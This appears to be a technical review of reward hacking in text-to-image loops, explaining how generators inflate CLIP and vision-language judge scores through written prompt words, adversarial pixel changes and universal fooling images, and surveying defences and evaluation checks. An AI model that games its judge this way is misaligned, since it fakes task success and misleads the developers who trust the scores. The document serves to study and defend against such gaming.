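# Gaming CLIP Scores and Vision-Language Judges in Image Generation Loops

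## How CLIP scores and vision-language judges steer image generation

A text-to-image model turns a written request, the prompt, into a picture. Developers and users usually generate several pictures, score them, and use the scores to decide which picture to keep, how to reword the prompt or how to adjust the model itself. Human scoring is slow and expensive, so a second model, the judge, usually does the scoring in this generation loop. Two kinds of judge are common. CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, measures how similar an image and a text are. A vision-language judge is usually a language model that also accepts images, and it returns a grade, an answer, a choice or a written comment.

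A working image generation loop raises the judge's score, but this improves the image only to the extent that the score reflects how well the image matches the request. Research on gaming, also known as reward hacking, concerns the gap between the score and the actual match.

Given the prompt "four red apples on a table", an image generator might produce any of three pictures. The first correctly shows four red apples on a table. The second, the lettered image, shows three apples and the word "four" written on the tabletop. The third, the glossy image, also shows three apples, with no writing but with studio lighting, waxy highlights and a softly blurred background. A person who counts the apples would reject the lettered and glossy images, but an automatic judge may not.

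### CLIP and the CLIPScore formula

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. The model has two parts. An image encoder converts a picture into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and a text encoder converts a text into a vector of the same length. The similarity of the two is the cosine of the angle between the vectors:

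cos(c, v) = (c · v) / (‖c‖ ‖v‖)

Here c is the vector of the text and v the vector of the image. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

Before training, the encoders place images and texts more or less arbitrarily. Each training step takes a batch of N images with their N captions, computes the cosine for all N × N pairings, and adjusts both encoders to raise the cosine for the N true pairs and lower it for the N² − N false ones. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, which gives over a billion false pairings per batch. They first tried training a model to predict the exact words of each caption, but found it much more efficient to learn only which whole text belongs to which image.

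To match a photograph of four apples with its caption during training, CLIP mostly has to rule out captions about dogs, bridges and football, and only rarely one about three apples. Training therefore does little to teach CLIP to count. CLIP did learn to read some of the text inside images, which Radford and colleagues list among the tasks it picked up in training. This ability explains much of the trouble with rendered text.

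Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, turned the cosine into a metric:

CLIPScore(c, v) = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

The constant 2.5 only rescales the score, so it does not change which of two images ranks higher. Hessel and colleagues never observed a negative cosine, and their values generally ran from about 0 to about 0.4, so multiplying by 2.5 spreads them over most of the range from 0 to 1. Many papers report the plain cosine as the "CLIP score", so 0.29 in one paper and 0.72 in another may describe the same match.

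Hessel and colleagues built CLIPScore to judge captions of existing pictures, and it did that well. In one test, they paired each correct caption with a copy in which one noun was wrong ("bicycle" for "motorcycle"), and CLIPScore ranked the correct caption higher 87.2% of the time. In image generation, the text stays fixed and the picture varies. A generator optimized to score well can produce pictures unlike anything in a captioning test, and the good results from 2021 do not cover such pictures.

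### What a vision-language judge returns

CLIP compresses the prompt into one vector before any comparison takes place, and much of the sentence structure gets lost. Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, give the standard illustration: CLIP tends to confuse "the horse is eating the grass" with "the grass is eating the horse". Their alternative, VQAScore, puts a question to a model that can answer questions about images. For the apples it would read: Does this figure show "four red apples on a table"? Please answer yes or no. The score is the probability that the model assigns to the answer "Yes",

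VQAScore(i, t) = P("Yes" | i, q(t)),

where i is the image and q(t) the question made from the text t. The result is one number for the whole prompt, and it gives no hint of which part of the prompt failed.

Other judges give a numerical grade. In *VIEScore* (2023), Ku, Jiang and colleagues prompt a general model to write a grade together with its reasons. With GPT-4o as the model, the grades correlated with human ratings at 0.4, against 0.45 between one human and another. A different route is to train a model on human votes between pairs of images. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley-Terry model, is that each image has a hidden quality r, and that the chance of a voter choosing image A over image B is

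P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

Training finds the values of r that best fit the votes, and r then serves as the grade. Such a reward model can score an image without comparing it to another. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) points out that this makes it suitable for thresholds and filters. The grade also reflects whatever the voters liked. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on about 5 million votes and note that it reflects general visual appeal without explicitly checking the prompt. The glossy image could therefore score well on it.

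A pairwise judge compares two images and picks one. This avoids the need for an absolute scale, but the verdict is only relative. Given the lettered image and the glossy image, the judge will pick a winner even though both have three apples. The verdict can also change when the two images swap places. *Think Before You Score* (2026) notes that a judge whose verdict changes this way still gets exactly 50% accuracy on that pair when the two orders are averaged, so a judge can be unreliable and still have a respectable average.

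The checklist form splits the prompt into questions. *TIFA* (2023) defines the score as the share of N questions for which the model's answer matches the answer that the prompt implies:

faithfulness = (number of matching answers) / N

For the apples, the questions might be whether the picture contains apples, whether they are red, whether they lie on a table, and how many there are. An image with three apples then gets 3/4, and the failed question identifies the fault. If the word "four" written in the image leads the model to miscount the three apples as four, the image gets a perfect score. Checklists can also fail on prompts that exclude something, because many later versions assume that the right answer to every question is "yes". In *DEPICT*, Ramos, Silva and colleagues (2026) found that this rule gave 19% accuracy on a test of negated descriptions. Comparing each answer from the image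 with an answer from the text alone raised accuracy to 88%.

Finally, a judge can write a critique, such as "one apple is missing", which the rest of the system uses to decide what to change. A critique alone cannot rank two candidates, so most systems combine it with another form of feedback.

These judges match human ratings more closely than CLIP does. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve metrics with human ratings of 2,400 image-text samples using Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. On prompts that specify a number of objects, CLIP reached 0.223, VQAScore 0.473 and TIFA 0.526. The images came from older generators such as Stable Diffusion 1.4, but newer judges show a similar gap. On the benchmark GenAI-Bench, Ramos and colleagues report 0.168 for CLIPScore and 0.628 for VQAScore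 running on the recent model Qwen3-VL-4B. No form of judge is best in every case. *Multimodal Language Models as Text-to-Image Model Evaluators* (Chen, Ross and colleagues, 2026) tested the "yes" probability and the checklist with five models on the same images, and the "yes" probability had the higher Spearman correlation on four of them. Even the best of these correlations leaves many images that the judge and humans rank differently, and a generation loop can find them.

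### Four loops, by what the score changes

**Model weights.** In reinforcement learning, the generator makes a group of images for each prompt, the judge scores them, and training adjusts the generator's weights to make high-scoring images more likely. This change affects every later prompt. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained the image model Janus-Pro this way for about 3,000 steps, with several rewards in turn. A common method, GRPO, subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) shows that when the scores are close together, this division can make a difference that may be meaningless affect the weights as much as a real one. If four pictures of apples score 0.700, 0.701, 0.702 and 0.703, the best one gets a normalized score of about 1.34, the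 same as if the scores had been 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8.

Best-of-n sampling makes n images from different random starting noise and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the generator. Kasaei and colleagues cite ImageSelect as an example. They also describe ReNO, which adjusts the starting noise itself by following the gradients of several judges, including CLIPScore. This gradient search can move towards images that random sampling would hardly ever reach.

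A score can steer generation through the prompt: a language model rewrites the request, the generator draws the new version, and the score determines whether the rewrite is kept. *MAESTRO* (Wan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses three forms of judge in one such loop. It finds faults with a checklist made from the original prompt, turns them into edits through written critiques, and uses a pairwise comparison to decide whether the new image replaces the best one so far. The loop needs only the generator's input and output, so it also works with closed-weight commercial models.

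An agent can run the whole workflow, which includes planning, looking up facts, generating the image, inspecting it, repairing it and deciding when to stop. *ImageRSI* (Han, Wang et al., 2026) describes such a system, which leaves the generator itself unchanged. The system first writes down the requirements in the request and keeps them fixed, so that no later step can drop a hard requirement. After the image is generated, a judge scores it on five aspects and names its defects. If the weighted score reaches 4.5 and no veto applies, the system delivers the image. Otherwise it rewrites the prompt to address the defects, at most twice. If no image passes, it delivers the highest-scoring one.

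Loops like this improve images. Han and colleagues compared strategies with the same budget of two images per request, counting how often the delivered image met every item on a separate checklist. Keeping the better of two images from the same prompt added 1.6 percentage points to a starting rate of 53.4%. A prompt rewrite that named the defect and kept the requirements fixed added 12.3 points. In their setting, a correct diagnosis helped far more than generating another image from the same prompt, so a wrong diagnosis also has more influence than a wrong score in best-of-n.

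### What counts as gaming

Hong and colleagues use the usual definition of reward hacking, in which optimising an imperfect proxy makes performance on the true objective worse. For image loops, it is more practical to define gaming slightly more widely, as a rise in the judge's score without a matching rise in what the score is meant to measure. If a loop moves from a plain picture of three apples to the lettered image and the score for matching the prompt goes up, that is gaming, even though the count was wrong before and is no worse now. This definition doesn't require intention, because a loop can game the judge just by repeating whatever scored well.

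When Ban and colleagues trained the generator FLUX.2-dev on a preference reward alone, the reward kept rising while the actual quality soon levelled off and then fell. They also report side effects similar to the lettered and glossy apples, including garbled text that nobody had requested and photorealism in pictures that should have been cartoons.

Gaming differs from ordinary judge noise. Two equally good pictures of four apples may get 0.91 and 0.88 for no reason a person could name. Such errors have no common direction, so they tend to cancel across many unselected images. In gaming, the overrated images share a feature, and the loop produces more of it. The distinction is less clear when a loop keeps only top scorers, because their high scores are partly luck. A rising score is not enough to identify gaming and has to be checked against an independent measurement, such as a count of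 the apples. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning outside image generation, uses a stronger judge to grade the same responses as the training judge and treats a growing gap between their scores as the sign of hacking.

A generator that takes a vague request literally is not gaming the judge. Xiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptSculptor*, give the example of a birthday picture for a friend who "is like a lion". The generator may draw an actual lion when the user meant that the friend is brave. The judge can correctly give this image a high score for matching the prompt, because the problem is that the prompt didn't make the user's meaning clear. Other prompts leave room for the generator to add details. Ban and colleagues sort prompts into strict, neutral and open, and penalise unrequested additions only for the strict ones, so flowers beside an Impressionist country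 road are acceptable. The sorting is uncertain, since their automatic labels agreed with human labels on 77.8% of prompts across the three classes, and on 89.5% when prompts were labelled only as strict or not strict.

The prompt "Four red apples on a table" doesn't specify the lighting, so a glossy picture of four apples satisfies it. But if gloss alone raises a score meant to measure how well the image matches the prompt, that part of the increase is gaming.

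### Guiding and certifying

A guiding judge steers the loop through scores or critiques, while a certifying judge decides whether an output passes or whether the developers may report an improvement. Many systems use one model for both jobs. In *GenAgent* (2026), a single model rewrites the prompt, judges the picture and decides when to stop.

PromptSculptor includes a self-evaluation step that computes a CLIP score and revises the prompt if the score falls below a threshold. Xiang and colleagues report that this step raised the average CLIP score from 0.257 to 0.263, but the gain is weak evidence that the step helps, because the step intervenes when CLIP scores are low. Two measures that were not used for the threshold provide stronger evidence. PickScore, a model trained on human preferences, also gave higher scores with the step, and twenty volunteers rated the complete system's images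 at 80 out of 100, against 70 for images from the unaltered prompts, even though the unaltered prompts had the highest CLIP score of all, 0.289. The volunteers did not rate a version without the self-evaluation step, so their ratings support the system as a whole but not that step in particular.

Han and colleagues separate guidance from evaluation more cleanly. Their internal judge guides the repairs and decides what to deliver, but the reported results come from a held-out judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, a separate model whose verdicts never return to the loop. Ban and colleagues went further and had people compare the finished models' images blind on the public Arena leaderboard, where their version of FLUX.2-dev gained 69 rating points. The separation is still incomplete, because the votes that trained their reward model came from the same leaderboard. If its voters tend to prefer glossy images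 to ones with the correct number of objects, the reward model has learned that preference, and the voters who evaluated the finished models may share it.

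## Why CLIP rewards pictures that contain the words of the prompt

The lettered image in the apple example contains three apples and the word "four". CLIP may score it above a plain picture of three apples because its image encoder gives a written word a vector close to that of the thing the word names. Using writing instead of drawing to raise an image's score is a typographic shortcut.

Researchers first described this property as a weakness in classification. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh and colleagues (2021) found individual units inside CLIP that respond to one idea in several forms. One unit responds to pictures of Spider-Man and to the written word "spider". When they laid the word "iPod" eight times over a photograph of a meerkat, CLIP gave the label "iPod" 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. The news site The Decoder described two more of their examples, in which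 CLIP classified an apple as an "iPod" because of a handwritten note and a poodle as a piggy bank because of some dollar signs. Such tricks are usually called typographic attacks.

To label a picture, CLIP compares it with one sentence per candidate label, such as "a photo of a meerkat", and turns the cosines into percentages:

P(label i) = exp(cos(wᵢ, v) / τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(wⱼ, v) / τ)

Here v is the vector of the image, wᵢ is the vector of the sentence for label i, and τ is a constant learned in training, about 0.01 in OpenAI's released models. Because τ is so small, a label whose cosine is 0.03 higher than another's gets a percentage e³, or about 20, times as large. The percentage for "iPod" can therefore be close to 100 even if its cosine is only a few hundredths higher than those of the other labels. Generation loops usually use the cosine itself as the score, so the effect of writing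 in the image looks much smaller there, although it can still decide which candidate wins.

An attacker can make CLIP mislabel a picture by writing a wrong word in it. The same effect can occur in a generation loop without an attacker, because the prompt supplies the word. Any candidate that happens to contain that word gets a scoring advantage, and selection or training can then make such images more common.

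### Captions that repeat the words in the picture

The most likely cause is CLIP's training data. The web is full of book covers, posters, advertisements and slides, and their captions often repeat the titles printed on them. CLIP's training objective rewards matching an image with its caption, and for a cookbook cover the printed title may be enough to make the match, whether or not the model recognises the soup in the photograph.

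Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, measured how common such pairs are in LAION-2B, an open dataset of about two billion image-text pairs from the web. They ran text-recognition software (OCR) on the images and compared the words it found with the captions:

repetition rate = (caption words that also appear in the image) / (all caption words)

For the caption "four red apples on a table", the lettered image has a rate of 1/6, while an image with the whole caption written on it has a rate of 1.

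In LAION-2B, 54.6% of the images contained writing. The average repetition rate was 15% for exact matches and 30% when the count allowed for the small spelling differences that OCR often introduces. Among the images with writing, 61% had a caption that included at least one exact word from the picture. The paper's introduction puts this share above 90%, but its own counts don't support that figure.

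These figures show that words in the images also appear in the captions, but not that they raise the score. To test whether they do, Lin and colleagues erased the writing, filled the gaps from the surrounding pixels and had OpenAI's CLIP compare the altered images with the original captions. As a control, they erased areas with the same shapes and positions as the writing in other images.

| Images with writing | Average CLIP score |
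|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.336 |
| All writing erased | 0.297 |
| Control for the above | 0.326 |
| Only the words repeated in the caption erased | 0.299 |
| Control for the above | 0.334 |

The repeated words therefore added about 0.035 to the CLIP score on average. The self-evaluation step in PromptSculptor raised the average CLIP score by 0.006. The two figures come from different images, but they suggest that writing in an image can easily change the score more than the improvements a loop is meant to find.

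Some images scored higher after their text was erased, because the text was a watermark or a name on a bag, unrelated to the caption. Large lettering did not reliably score higher than small lettering, so a word that a person would overlook can still affect the score.

In another test, Lin and colleagues printed single words on plain backgrounds and used OpenAI's CLIP to compare each image with its word. The images scored 0.317 on average. Real LAION-2B images without writing averaged 0.322 against their captions, even though LAION had already discarded pairs that scored below 0.28. A word on a plain background therefore scores about as well as a real image does with its caption, though the comparison is rough because captions are longer than one word.

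OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP trained on LAION-2B, averaged 0.368 on the bare words. This may be because OpenAI's CLIP selected the pairs for LAION-2B and favoured those with repeated words, so OpenCLIP learned to respond to writing even more strongly than OpenAI's model. CC12M, a dataset of web images filtered by rules instead of CLIP scores, has a repetition rate of 17% on the lenient count, against LAION's 30%, but the datasets also differ in other ways. OpenAI has not released the training data for its own CLIP, so the cause can only be inferred for the original model.

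### Training with and without written words

Lin and colleagues tested the cause more directly by training small CLIP models from scratch on different subsets of LAION-2B's image-caption pairs, using the same training method each time. They mainly measured accuracy on ImageNet, where the model sorts photographs into 1,000 classes without further training.

A model with a ResNet-50 image encoder, trained on 12 million image-text pairs, reached 36.0% accuracy when the pairs were chosen at random, 40.9% when none of the images contained writing, and only 12.9% when all of them did. The ranking was the same with a second type of encoder.

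Text in the images did not cause this fall by itself. In a further test with 3 million pairs, a model trained on images that all contained text, with captions that repeated none of it, reached 19.3% accuracy, close to the 20.4% from a random subset of the same size. Accuracy fell to 3.1% when at least 30% of the caption words appeared in the image, and to 1.2% when all of them did. A model that can match most images to their captions by spelling can do so without learning much about what things look like. Captions in the high-repetition subsets were also shorter on average, which may explain part of the drop.

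Lin and colleagues also grouped the pairs by how much CLIP score they lost when the writing was erased. The groups that depended most on writing had the highest scores and produced the worst models:

| Loss of CLIP score when writing is erased | Average CLIP score before erasure | ImageNet accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 (score rises) | 0.319 | 18.1% |
| 0 or more | 0.339 | 12.6% |
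| 0.1 or more | 0.351 | 4.1% |
| 0.2 or more | 0.360 | 1.7% |
| 0.3 or more | 0.376 | 0.9% |

Filtering a dataset for the image-text pairs with the highest CLIP scores therefore tends to keep pairs from which a model learns little about pictures. Best-of-n sampling applies the same kind of selection to generated images, so candidates that contain words from the prompt are more likely to be chosen.

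Filtering the training data can reduce the bias. Lin and colleagues trained another model on 107 million LAION pairs after removing every image with detected writing. Its average score for bare words was 0.163, about half that of OpenAI's CLIP. Its ImageNet accuracy was also lower, at 52.6% against 63.3%, but it was trained on about a quarter as many different pairs, so it's unclear how much of the difference comes from removing images with writing.

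### How written words reach the image vector

Many CLIP models cut an image into patches and pass them through a stack of layers. An extra vector, the class token, goes through the same layers, and its final state becomes the image vector v. In each layer, several attention heads bring information from the patches into the class token, and then a small network called an MLP block transforms the token.

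*Dyslexify* (2025) traces information about written words through these layers. The attention layers add it to the class token, where a simple linear classifier can detect it, while the MLP blocks remove or obscure some of it. The paper's defence against typographic attacks therefore suppresses what a set of attention heads, called a typographic circuit, contributes to the class token. It leaves the rest of the computation unchanged.

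Finding the right heads is the difficult part. *Dyslexify* adds heads to the circuit one at a time based on their attention weights. According to *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026), this search becomes noisier as models get deeper. That paper proposes identifying the heads by their causal effect, without labelled examples.

Ospanov, Jalali and Farnia (2024), in *Scendi Score*, change the finished image vector instead. From many image-text pairs, they calculate the matrix Γ that best predicts an image's vector from the vector of its text, and then subtract the prediction:

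v′ = v − Γc

Here c is the vector of the text whose influence the method is meant to cancel. In one example, the image is a generated picture of a pumpkin next to an ostrich, and the text to cancel is either "pumpkin" or "ostrich". The method is also used to reduce the influence of visible text.

Subtraction suits an apple labeled "iPod" because the unwanted word and the object are different. It is much less useful against the typographic shortcut. If the prompt asks for apples and the image has the word "apples" written on it, subtracting "apples" cancels both the writing and the painted apples. The pumpkin example shows that subtraction can cancel a depicted object, since the pumpkin there was part of the picture.

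### The size of the effect, and a learned defence

*SCAM* (2025) offers the largest set of real photographs for measuring typographic attacks, with 1,162 images across hundreds of object categories and attack words. The attacks significantly reduced the performance of the models tested. Digitally added and handwritten words had very similar effects, which supports using synthetic images in this research. Larger vision-language models were also vulnerable, so written words can mislead judges that answer questions.

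Azuma and Matsui (2023), in *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, measured how much accuracy CLIP loses on ten classification datasets when images contain misleading text. Its average accuracy was 61.6% on the original images and 34.6% with a wrong label written on each one. RegionCLIP, which builds on CLIP to find objects within a picture, had the same weakness. Its score on a standard detection measure fell from 65.5 to 25.0 when the object regions contained misleading words.

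Their defence leaves both of CLIP's encoders unchanged. It inserts one artificial word, the prefix, before the name of the object, so that "a photo of a dog" becomes "a photo of a [prefix] dog". Training adjusts only the vector of this prefix and minimises

L = L₀ + 3L₁.

L₀ is the classification error on images with a wrong word added. L₁ measures how much the prefix changes CLIP's predictions on the original images, and it keeps the prefix from distorting the meaning of "dog". Without L₁, accuracy on the original images fell to 55.4%.

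The complete method raised accuracy on the altered images from 34.6% to 44.2%, recovering a little over a third of the loss, and left accuracy on the original images at 60.9%. On three sets of real photographs with misleading labels, it raised average accuracy from 46.8% to 64.5%. An earlier method, which applies a learned projection to CLIP's output to separate spelling from visual content, did almost as well on the real photographs but reduced accuracy on the original images to 49.5%.

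These tests all use wrong words, but a generation loop can raise its score by adding words from the prompt. Azuma and Matsui also ran a small test of that case with VQGAN+CLIP, an early image generator. It starts from an arbitrary image and, guided only by CLIP, changes it step by step to raise its similarity to the prompt. For the prompts "peas", "corn" and "flower", it produced pictures that showed the object and also contained the word, although nobody had asked for writing.

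With the prefix in the prompt, the pictures still showed the objects, but nonsense strings replaced the prompt words. The prefix seems to have removed the reward for correct spelling but not for letter-like shapes. Azuma and Matsui give only a few example images as evidence and did not count how often words appeared with and without the prefix.

### Reinforcement learning on drawing code

Pixel generators have to learn the shape of each letter before they can take the shortcut of writing the prompt into the picture. The shortcut is much easier for a language model that writes SVG, a format that describes a picture as rectangles, circles, curves and other elements. SVG has a text element, so the model can copy the prompt into the picture with a single line of code.

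Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models*, trained the language model Qwen-2.5-7B to write SVG drawings. They used reinforcement learning, with a reward based on the rendered image. In its simplest version the reward is

r = f × (cos(c, v) + 1) / 2.

The factor f is 1 if the output has the required format and renders without errors, and 0 otherwise. The cosine comes from CLIP or SigLIP, a later model of the same kind that Chen and colleagues used for their main results.

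They write that CLIP rewards "can be gamed by rendering the caption verbatim". To prevent this, they set f to 0 in both training and evaluation for any output that contains one of SVG's three text tags, so such a drawing gets no reward however well it matches the caption. They also left text-centred drawings, such as letters, out of the training data.

Chen and colleagues document the exploit but do not report how often the model wrote out the caption without the ban. The ban blocks text elements, the easiest way to add words, but the model can still draw letters as shapes, since a few straight or curved strokes can form a word. This takes more code and more precision, but a legible word would still raise the reward. A check of the code misses these drawn words, but a check of the rendered image for writing would catch them as well as text elements.

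The model did learn to draw when text tags were banned. Its score on a test of colours, shapes, spatial relations and counts rose from 8.8 to 60.8 out of 100. Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview, which had no part in the reward, graded the test. The result suggests that a similarity reward can teach a model a good deal about drawing once the easiest shortcut is removed.

*Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation* (2025) reports that CLIP rewards were too weak for text-to-SVG training, because simple vector drawings look very different from the photographs that CLIP learned from. The project used a vision-language judge instead. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, however, even the smallest CLIP model worked as a reward. Training with it raised the share of questions about the images that another model answered correctly from 0.325 to 0.545, and training with SigLIP raised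 it to 0.596. The two projects trained different models on different data, so the weakness may be specific to one setting.

### TikZero's redaction test

The shortcut is harder to recognise in scientific diagrams because they normally contain labels. *TikZero* (Belouadi, Ilg and colleagues, 2025) compared models that turn a caption into code for TikZ, a drawing language popular with scientists. The comparison measures how much of a CLIP score can come from copied words.

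AutomaTikZ v2 receives the caption as ordinary text and can easily copy parts of it into the figure's labels. TikZero first converts the caption into vectors like those an image encoder would produce, so the component that writes the code never receives the caption's words. Belouadi and colleagues suspected that AutomaTikZ v2 had the higher CLIPScore mainly because it copied more.

To find out, Belouadi and colleagues applied the ROT13 cipher to all visible text in the generated figures. ROT13 replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so "apples" becomes "nccyrf". The figures keep their lines, boxes and arrows, and their labels stay the same length but no longer match the captions. The researchers then recalculated CLIPScore, using SigLIP for the vectors and multiplying the results by 100.

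| Model | Original score | Score with ciphered text | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutomaTikZ v2 | 15.8 | 8.0 | 50.8% |
| TikZero, cosine version | 10.1 | 7.2 | 71.9% |
| TikZero, squared-error version | 10.6 | 8.2 | 77.8% |
| TikZero+ | 24.2 | 11.5 | 47.5% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8 | 13.3 | 41.9% |

The cosine and squared-error versions of TikZero differ only in the error measure used in training. Unlike these two versions, TikZero+ receives the caption as text.

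Before the change, AutomaTikZ v2 led the cosine version by 5.7 points and the squared-error version by 5.2. Afterwards, its lead over the cosine version was 0.8 points, about 86% smaller, and it trailed the squared-error version by 0.2. Most of its apparent advantage in matching figures to captions had come from matching text in the figures to text in the captions.

The ratio in the last column is the score with ciphered text divided by the original score. It estimates how much of the score remains when the labels stop matching the caption, so a high ratio means that the score depended little on matching words. For AutomaTikZ v2, about half of the score remains.

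The ratio is limited as a measure of gaming because it does not separate copied words that belong in the figure from copied words that replace missing content. Figures made by people for the same captions had the same ratio as AutomaTikZ v2, 50.8%, because a good diagram also repeats terms from its caption. The ratio also does not measure quality. An older version of AutomaTikZ kept 75% of its score, but its original score was only 4.0. The ciphered labels may themselves lower the score, as unrelated writing sometimes did in the LAION images, so the drawing could contribute somewhat more than the ratio implies.

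Belouadi and colleagues showed annotators figures from four models for each of 100 test cases and asked which were most and least similar to the caption, then repeated this for the reference image. The answers give each model a score between −1 and 1. AutomaTikZ v2 scored slightly higher than the cosine version of TikZero on similarity to the caption (−0.18 against −0.25), but much lower on similarity to the reference image (−0.26 against −0.02). The copied labels may have slightly improved its caption ratings from people too, but the figures themselves were worse.

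GPT-4o had the lowest ratio in the table, and Belouadi and colleagues suggest that caption copying may inflate its score. But the annotators ranked it first on both questions, with 0.40 for the caption and 0.27 for the image. It also kept the highest CLIPScore after the cipher, so the redaction test corrects the size of its lead without changing its rank.

None of these figures came from a loop that optimised CLIPScore. The models copied words because captions and labels overlap in their training data or because copying was easy, and copying still raised their scores. In a loop that trains on the score, AutomaTikZ v2's 5.7-point lead over TikZero would strongly reinforce copying.

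### Prompts that ask for text

Sometimes the prompt asks for writing in the image, so including it is not a shortcut. Examples are a birthday card with a name on it, a labelled diagram and a shop sign that reads "OPEN". A judge that ignored the writing in these images would miss important errors in the text.

The defences described so far work badly for prompts that ask for writing in the picture. Suppressing the attention heads that carry written words makes CLIP less able to tell a correct sign from a misspelt one. Azuma and Matsui's prefix encourages nonsense strings where the user wanted a word. A penalty on all writing that OCR finds, which has been used in a contest metric, would lower the score of a correct shop sign.

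Chen and colleagues avoided the problem in their test of single objects by removing prompts with words such as "letter", "number", "sign", "label" and "logo". This makes the test fairer as a measure of drawing, but the results don't cover requests for text. The list of 80 objects for their other test still includes a stop sign, which a model could letter only by drawing the word "STOP" from shapes.

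Removing writing from the training data also makes a model worse at reading. Lin and colleagues trained BLIP, a model that can describe images, on several of their LAION subsets. When trained on a random subset, it scored 53.7 on captions that require reading and 115.6 on captions of ordinary photographs. Training only on images without writing lowered the reading score to 41.5 and raised the score for ordinary photographs slightly, to 116.2. Training only on images with writing raised the reading score to 92.1 but lowered the score for ordinary photographs to 108.9.

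A prompt can ask for both an object and its name, such as "four red apples beside a sign that says 'four red apples'". If an image has a correct sign but only three apples, an ordinary CLIP score would count the sign twice, as the requested sign and as evidence of four apples. A ban on writing would reject even a perfect image. To avoid both problems, the judge has to check the sign's wording separately and count the apples with the sign covered up.

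## How a CLIP score can rise with no words and no better picture

A CLIP score can also rise when an image contains no writing, for two reasons. First, small adversarial changes to the pixels move the image vector a long way while a person still sees the same picture. Second, CLIP matches images to text coarsely, detecting the objects and colours in a picture but often missing which colour belongs to which object, how many objects there are and how they are arranged.

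### A brighter score for the same photograph

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *FuseDream*, demonstrated adversarial detail in two ways. In the first, they altered a photograph with the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step:

I′ = I + ε · sign(∇s(T, I))

Here I is the image, T is the text, s is the cosine similarity of their CLIP embeddings, and ε is a small number. The gradient ∇s shows whether raising or lowering each colour value in the image would increase s, and the step moves each value by ε in that direction. The altered photograph looked almost identical to the original but had a much higher CLIP score.

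Such tiny changes work because their effects add up. Many CLIP models take images of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 values in total. If the change to each value adds a millionth to the cosine, the changes together add about 0.15, roughly half the score of a typical well-matched image and caption. Random noise of the same strength has far less effect because its contributions mostly cancel.

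The second case shows the same thing happening inside a generation loop. Liu and colleagues used BigGAN, an older generator that turns a list of numbers, the latent code, into a picture. They started from a code that produced a dog and adjusted it step by step to raise the CLIP score for "A photo of a cat". The score rose, but the picture still showed a dog, with only slightly different colours. Nobody was trying to fool CLIP, and the optimiser reached this result just by following the gradient towards a higher score.

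### AugCLIP and its limits

Their remedy, AugCLIP, scores many randomly altered copies of the image and takes the average:

s_Aug(T, I) = E[s(T, I′)], with I′ drawn at random from π(· | I)

The distribution π(· | I) produces copies of I with random changes of colour, position and size, or with a random patch cut out. Adversarial detail depends on exact pixel values in exact places, so most of these changes disrupt it. Real content survives them because a slightly shifted cat is still a cat, and CLIP saw many such changes in training. When Liu and colleagues repeated the second case with AugCLIP, the dog soon turned into a white cat, and the ordinary CLIP score rose about as much as before.

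AugCLIP averages the score over altered copies of an image, which removes only errors that change from copy to copy. For example, if adversarial detail adds 0.10 to the score of the exact image but only 0.01 to that of a typical altered copy, it raises the AugCLIP score by about 0.01. If a written word adds 0.03 and stays legible in nearly all the copies, nearly all of that 0.03 remains in the average. Averaging also doesn't remove undeserved score from a picture with the wrong number of apples or two colours swapped, because shifting or resizing the picture doesn't correct the mistake.

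Liu and colleagues also compared finished images using two judges. Each judge had to pick an image's caption from 100 candidates, and the table gives the percentage of correct picks.

| Images | CLIP picks the caption | A separate retrieval model picks the caption |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 82.8% | 68.6% |
| FuseDream | 98.5% | 66.1% |
| BigSleep | 91.9% | 28.8% |
| DM-GAN | 65.5% | 91.9% |

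FuseDream and an earlier program, BigSleep, both search BigGAN's latent codes for images that score well on CLIP. DM-GAN was instead trained to score well on the separate retrieval model. All three scored higher than real photographs on the model that guided them and lower than photographs on the other. FuseDream fell only slightly short on the retrieval model, so its images do match their captions reasonably well, but its lead of almost 16 points over photographs appears only on CLIP. BigSleep did much worse on the retrieval model. AugCLIP may explain part of the difference between the two programs, but FuseDream also starts from the best of 10,000 random images, and the table does not separate the two effects.

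### One image for many prompts

An adversarial image can score well on many prompts at once. Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, searched for a single image that CLIP would match to the titles of ten famous paintings. They maximised the lowest of the ten scores, so that the image could not neglect any title:

maximise min(s(x, c₁), …, s(x, c₁₀))

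The real paintings scored between 0.27 and 0.33 with their own titles. An image that began as random noise and was adjusted along the gradient for 1,000 steps scored 0.54 or 0.55 with every title, though it showed nothing a person could recognise. A second image began as an ordinary picture whose colour values could each change by at most 15 on the scale from 0 to 255. It still looked like a picture, with some odd patterns, and scored between 0.45 and 0.49.

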